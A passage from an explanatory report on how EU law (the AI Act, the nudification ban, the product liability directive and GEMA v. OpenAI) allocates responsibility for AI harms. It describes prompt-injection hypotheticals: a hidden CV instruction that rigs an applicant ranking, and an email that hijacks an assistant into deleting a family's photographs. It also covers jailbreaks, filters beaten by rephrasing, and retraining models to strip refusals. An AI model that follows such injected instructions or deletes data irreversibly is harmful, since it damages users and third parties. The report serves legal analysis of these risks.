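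These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants, and one applicant hides an instruction in his CV that makes the software rank him first. The other applicants lose out, but until December 2027 the software's provider has no duty under Article 15 to prevent this. Even then, a product already on the market can generally stay exempt until its provider significantly changes the design.

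The Act also doesn't give a measurable definition of "robust". Riegler and colleagues warn that if regulators use raw jailbreak rates, they could penalise models that are safe in practice, since some apparent jailbreaks turn out to be refusals.

Companies that use high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to supervise the system, watch for problems and keep its logs for at least six months. Those logs could help a victim prove an attack.

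Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system it didn't build if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. For example, a recruitment agency that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants would take on the provider's duties, including robustness. The chatbot's original provider would have to give the agency technical documentation, tell it about known weaknesses and let it test the system.

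The original provider owes none of this help, however, if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the agency responsible for a system it can't properly inspect. The agency could avoid this by choosing a supplier that allows the use, if one exists.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations and, if necessary, restrict a model's availability.

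A developer's tests show only what its own testers got the model to do. Riegler and colleagues treat the results as a lower limit on what the model can do, because someone with better tools might get more out of it. They want developers to publish their test conditions and independent testers to have access.

### The ban on undressing tools

The EU's ban on "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that produce realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

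A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent that and to correct misuse. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also account for foreseeable attempts to get round them.

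This test addresses whether a company is responsible when a jailbreak works, a question Minnesota's law leaves to the courts. In the EU, one successful jailbreak wouldn't by itself put the provider in breach, but ignoring a jailbreak that users openly share could. A filter that anyone can beat by rephrasing a request would probably be inadequate.

Many of the pictures in the Grok scandal would have fallen outside the ban, which doesn't cover partially nude pictures in which intimate parts aren't visible, such as an ordinary bikini picture of an adult.

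Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make the prohibited material. A man who uses AI to make a fake nude of a colleague for his own amusement isn't a deployer under the Act, so he could be punished only under other law, such as national criminal law.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million. The fines do not go to the woman in the picture, who has to rely on national laws that protect her image, privacy and dignity.

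It is also unclear how strictly regulators will interpret "adequate". Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The Commission itself will supervise AI systems built into very large platforms, which should include Grok on X.

Smaller sites may be harder to control. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were linked to sexual deepfakes. Only eight, all women, appeared in fake images still online. Another 22 were featured on pages with a link to an undressing app beside their biography or portrait. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover such "gateway" pages. They also point out that EU law sets no fixed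 deadline for removing fake intimate pictures, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom require removal within 48 hours.

### Compensation for a family's lost photographs

The AI Act doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. They can seek compensation under the directive in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a law from 1985. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old law still covers earlier ones. However, an update that substantially changes an earlier product and its risks can bring that product under the new rules.

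Suppose that in 2027 a family asks its AI assistant to sort its inbox. A hidden instruction in an email causes the assistant to permanently delete 15 years of the family's photographs. The family pays a specialist €1,500 to recover some of them. The company that sold the assistant also built it, using a model it rents from a developer.

The AI Act is little help here. An ordinary email assistant isn't a high-risk system, so Article 15 doesn't apply. The developer may have had to test its model under Article 55, but that duty mainly concerns large-scale harm.

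The directive is more useful because it treats software as a product, even if it runs in the cloud. The family has to prove that the assistant was defective, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a weakness in cybersecurity can count as a defect.

The family could argue that people can expect an assistant to ask before it permanently deletes thousands of photographs, whatever an email tells it to do. The company might reply that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection. But a confirmation step, or a folder that keeps deleted files for a month, would have prevented the loss even if the injection succeeded. A warning in the instructions wouldn't protect the company either, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

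Suppose instead that the assistant asked before deleting files and resisted nearly all attacks, but an unusually skilled attacker still got through. A court might then decide that the assistant was as safe as the public could expect, and the family would bear the loss. The directive therefore leaves victims with much of the remaining risk of a well-made product. It is less strict than the US rule for blasting with dynamite, under which even careful companies must pay.

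### Proving the defect

The family can't see how the model works or how the company tested it. If the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the assistant's logs and the results of its prompt injection tests. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the assistant was defective.

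The court must make the same presumption if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family only has to show that a defect was likely, and a similar rule applies to proving that the defect caused the loss. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

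Under the state-of-the-art defence, the company also isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. This would be hard to prove for prompt injection, which security agencies and the developers themselves have described in public. The defence doesn't help a company that knew of a weakness but couldn't fix it. It is more likely to succeed if the attack was of a completely new kind, though member states can remove the defence for certain products.

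### Who pays the family

Under the directive, if the assistant was defective, the company owes the full €1,500 even if the attacker was much more to blame. The directive's own example of a third party who contributes to the damage is someone who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. In some US states, by contrast, a company that was 10% at fault would owe only 10% of the loss.

The developer may be liable too if its model was defective and made the assistant defective. The two companies would then be jointly and severally liable, so the family could recover full compensation from either one. But the developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the assistant's design, such as the missing confirmation step. If either company is based outside the EU, the family can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

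The companies can't use their terms of service to exclude or cap what they owe the family, but they can agree between themselves on who ends up paying. A special provision lets a small software firm have its customer waive any right to reimbursement from the firm, which could protect a start-up that supplies part of an agent.

A court may reduce the award if the family was careless, for example by failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage. The directive doesn't specify whether keeping no backup counts as carelessness. The family has three years to sue, starting when it knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market.

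### What the directive leaves out

Small changes to the story can leave the family with no claim under the directive.

| What the hijacked assistant does | What the directive covers |
|---|---|
| Deletes the only copies of the family's photographs | The cost of recovering them, and distress if national law allows |
| Deletes photographs that the family can restore for free | Usually nothing |
| Deletes a dental practice's files | Nothing |
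| Sends the family's savings to a thief | Nothing, because the loss is purely financial |
| Sends private photographs to a stranger | Nothing for the loss of privacy itself |

The EU's product liability directive limits claims for data used for work more strictly than claims for other property. If a mother also uses some of her family photographs for work, she can't claim for losing them, although she could claim for a laptop she used for both work and family life. Lawmakers excluded such data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. Companies can't claim at all, because the directive compensates only individuals.

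Victims may have claims under other laws. If a company broke EU data protection law, someone whose private photographs leaked as a result can seek compensation, including for distress. Claims for stolen money fall mainly under payment rules.

A woman shown in a fake nude picture can claim under the directive only if she suffered medically recognised psychological harm or another kind of damage it covers. Humiliation or lost work alone isn't enough. She need not have used the product, but she may struggle to prove that it was defective. The directive takes account of foreseeable misuse if the misuse is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", but its examples are inattentive workers and children, who are quite different from a man who jailbreaks an image generator to humiliate someone. The court would presume a defect, making her claim easier, if the provider had broken the ban on undressing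 tools and the court accepted that ban as a safety rule meant to protect her.

### National laws come first

Unlike the AI Act, a directive mostly takes effect through national laws. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for passing them. If a country misses the deadline, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. She may have a claim against the state for the delay, but recovering €1,500 that way would be slow. The family in the example would therefore have to check whether its country had passed the new law before relying on these rules.

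National laws must offer the same level of protection, with a few exceptions. Countries can decide how to calculate awards and whether to compensate distress, so two families that lose the same photographs may receive different amounts. Countries can also set up funds to compensate victims when the responsible company is insolvent or no one is liable. Under the directive, such funds should preferably not rely on public money.

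### Agents built from other companies' models

A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, and it can matter more than the model. Riegler and colleagues planted nine weaknesses in a program. A very small model found all nine with a purpose-built harness, but without the harness it found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program.

Riegler and colleagues conclude that whoever assembles the harness should have to assess what the whole system can do, because that party controls the system and can foresee its effects. They argue that the AI Act does not clearly cover that party. A company might use its harness only for internal tests and never put it on the market. The rule on modifying a high-risk system may not apply if the company started with a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies such a model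 becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and building a harness involves no training.

The gap is narrower for ordinary products. A company that sells an agent under its own name is its provider, and the Act also counts a company's first use of its own system as putting it into service. But unless the agent is high-risk or prohibited, its provider has few duties to protect it against hijacking.

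The liability directive deals with these companies better. A company that makes a finished agent is its manufacturer and is liable for defects in the parts it chose to include, even a free model from a volunteer project. The family can therefore sue without first working out whether the model or the harness failed. Riegler and colleagues don't propose a rule on who should pay when a harness causes harm, but the directive already largely provides one for consumer products.

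### Models anyone can retrain

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a model for free is exempt. It does cover free products supplied as part of a business. For instance, it applies when a company provides software in exchange for personal data that it uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

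The position is less clear when a large company publishes a model's weights free of charge to attract developers to its other services. The release looks commercial, but the company could reply that the directive doesn't normally treat publication on an open repository as putting software on the market. The parties may also dispute whether the model is open source, because the directive describes open-source licences as letting anyone run, change and share the software, and some open-weight licences restrict use of the model.

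Even a commercial publisher has a good defence if someone else removed the safeguards. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others also becomes a manufacturer. If someone retrains a model to produce nude pictures and sells it as an app, a victim can claim against that person, if she can find them. The publisher can argue that the model wasn't defective when it was released. The victim would then have to argue that its safeguards were so easy to remove that it was defective from the start.

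The undressing ban leads to a similar result. The app's maker clearly breaks it, because undressing people is the purpose of his product. The original publisher may be safe if the model needed "significant technical modification" before it could produce such pictures. It may also have fewer duties to correct misuse, since the European Union's amendments take account of how a company released its system, including whether the release was open source. Fewer duties are realistic once people have downloaded copies, but they give publishers less reason to make safeguards hard to remove. This may be why Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly.

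Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests usually takes far less, so the person who does it normally avoids those duties, even though they have removed the model's main protection.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

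In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the losses that the product liability directive leaves out. It would have helped individuals and businesses sue over someone's carelessness under national law, and it would have covered any harm that national law compensates, including financial loss and discrimination.

The proposal's two main parts would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, required courts to presume that a company's carelessness caused what its AI system did. With that presumption, victims wouldn't have had to explain the system's inner workings, but in most cases they would still have had to prove the carelessness.

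In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The dental practice whose files an attacker wipes now has to rely on its contracts and on national negligence rules, which vary. It may not get the help with disclosure and proof that the family with the lost photographs gets.

The proposal would have given victims of hijacked agents only limited help, however. An ordinary assistant isn't high-risk, so the disclosure rule wouldn't have applied to it, and the practice could have used the presumption only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The proposal also wouldn't have decided how careful a company has to be about prompt injection.

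### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German copyright case shows that courts can still hold AI companies responsible under older laws. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI because its chatbot reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI argued that the users were responsible because the chatbot had produced the lyrics in response to their prompts.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on its claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). It held OpenAI responsible rather than the users, because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had largely determined the output by choosing the training data and by training and operating the models. The court found that OpenAI infringed copyright both when its models memorised the lyrics and when the chatbot reproduced them. It dismissed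 a separate claim that OpenAI had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to their writers.

The court recognised that removing training data from a finished model is difficult, but still held OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that this could require filters, licences or retraining. A developer that can't remove the data from its model may therefore have to control the model's output.

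The same reasoning would apply well to users who simply asked Grok to put a woman in a bikini. It is less helpful to someone harmed by a jailbreak, because the court relied partly on how simple the prompts were. If a user had spent hours getting round a filter to extract the lyrics, OpenAI would have had a better argument that the user was responsible, or at least shared the responsibility. Copyright law also has its own rules on who makes a copy, so the judgment doesn't settle who pays for fraud or a fake picture.

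OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The case was still pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court in May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that a Hungarian case before the EU's highest court, C-250/25, raises some of the same copyright questions, so that court may give the final answer on memorised lyrics.
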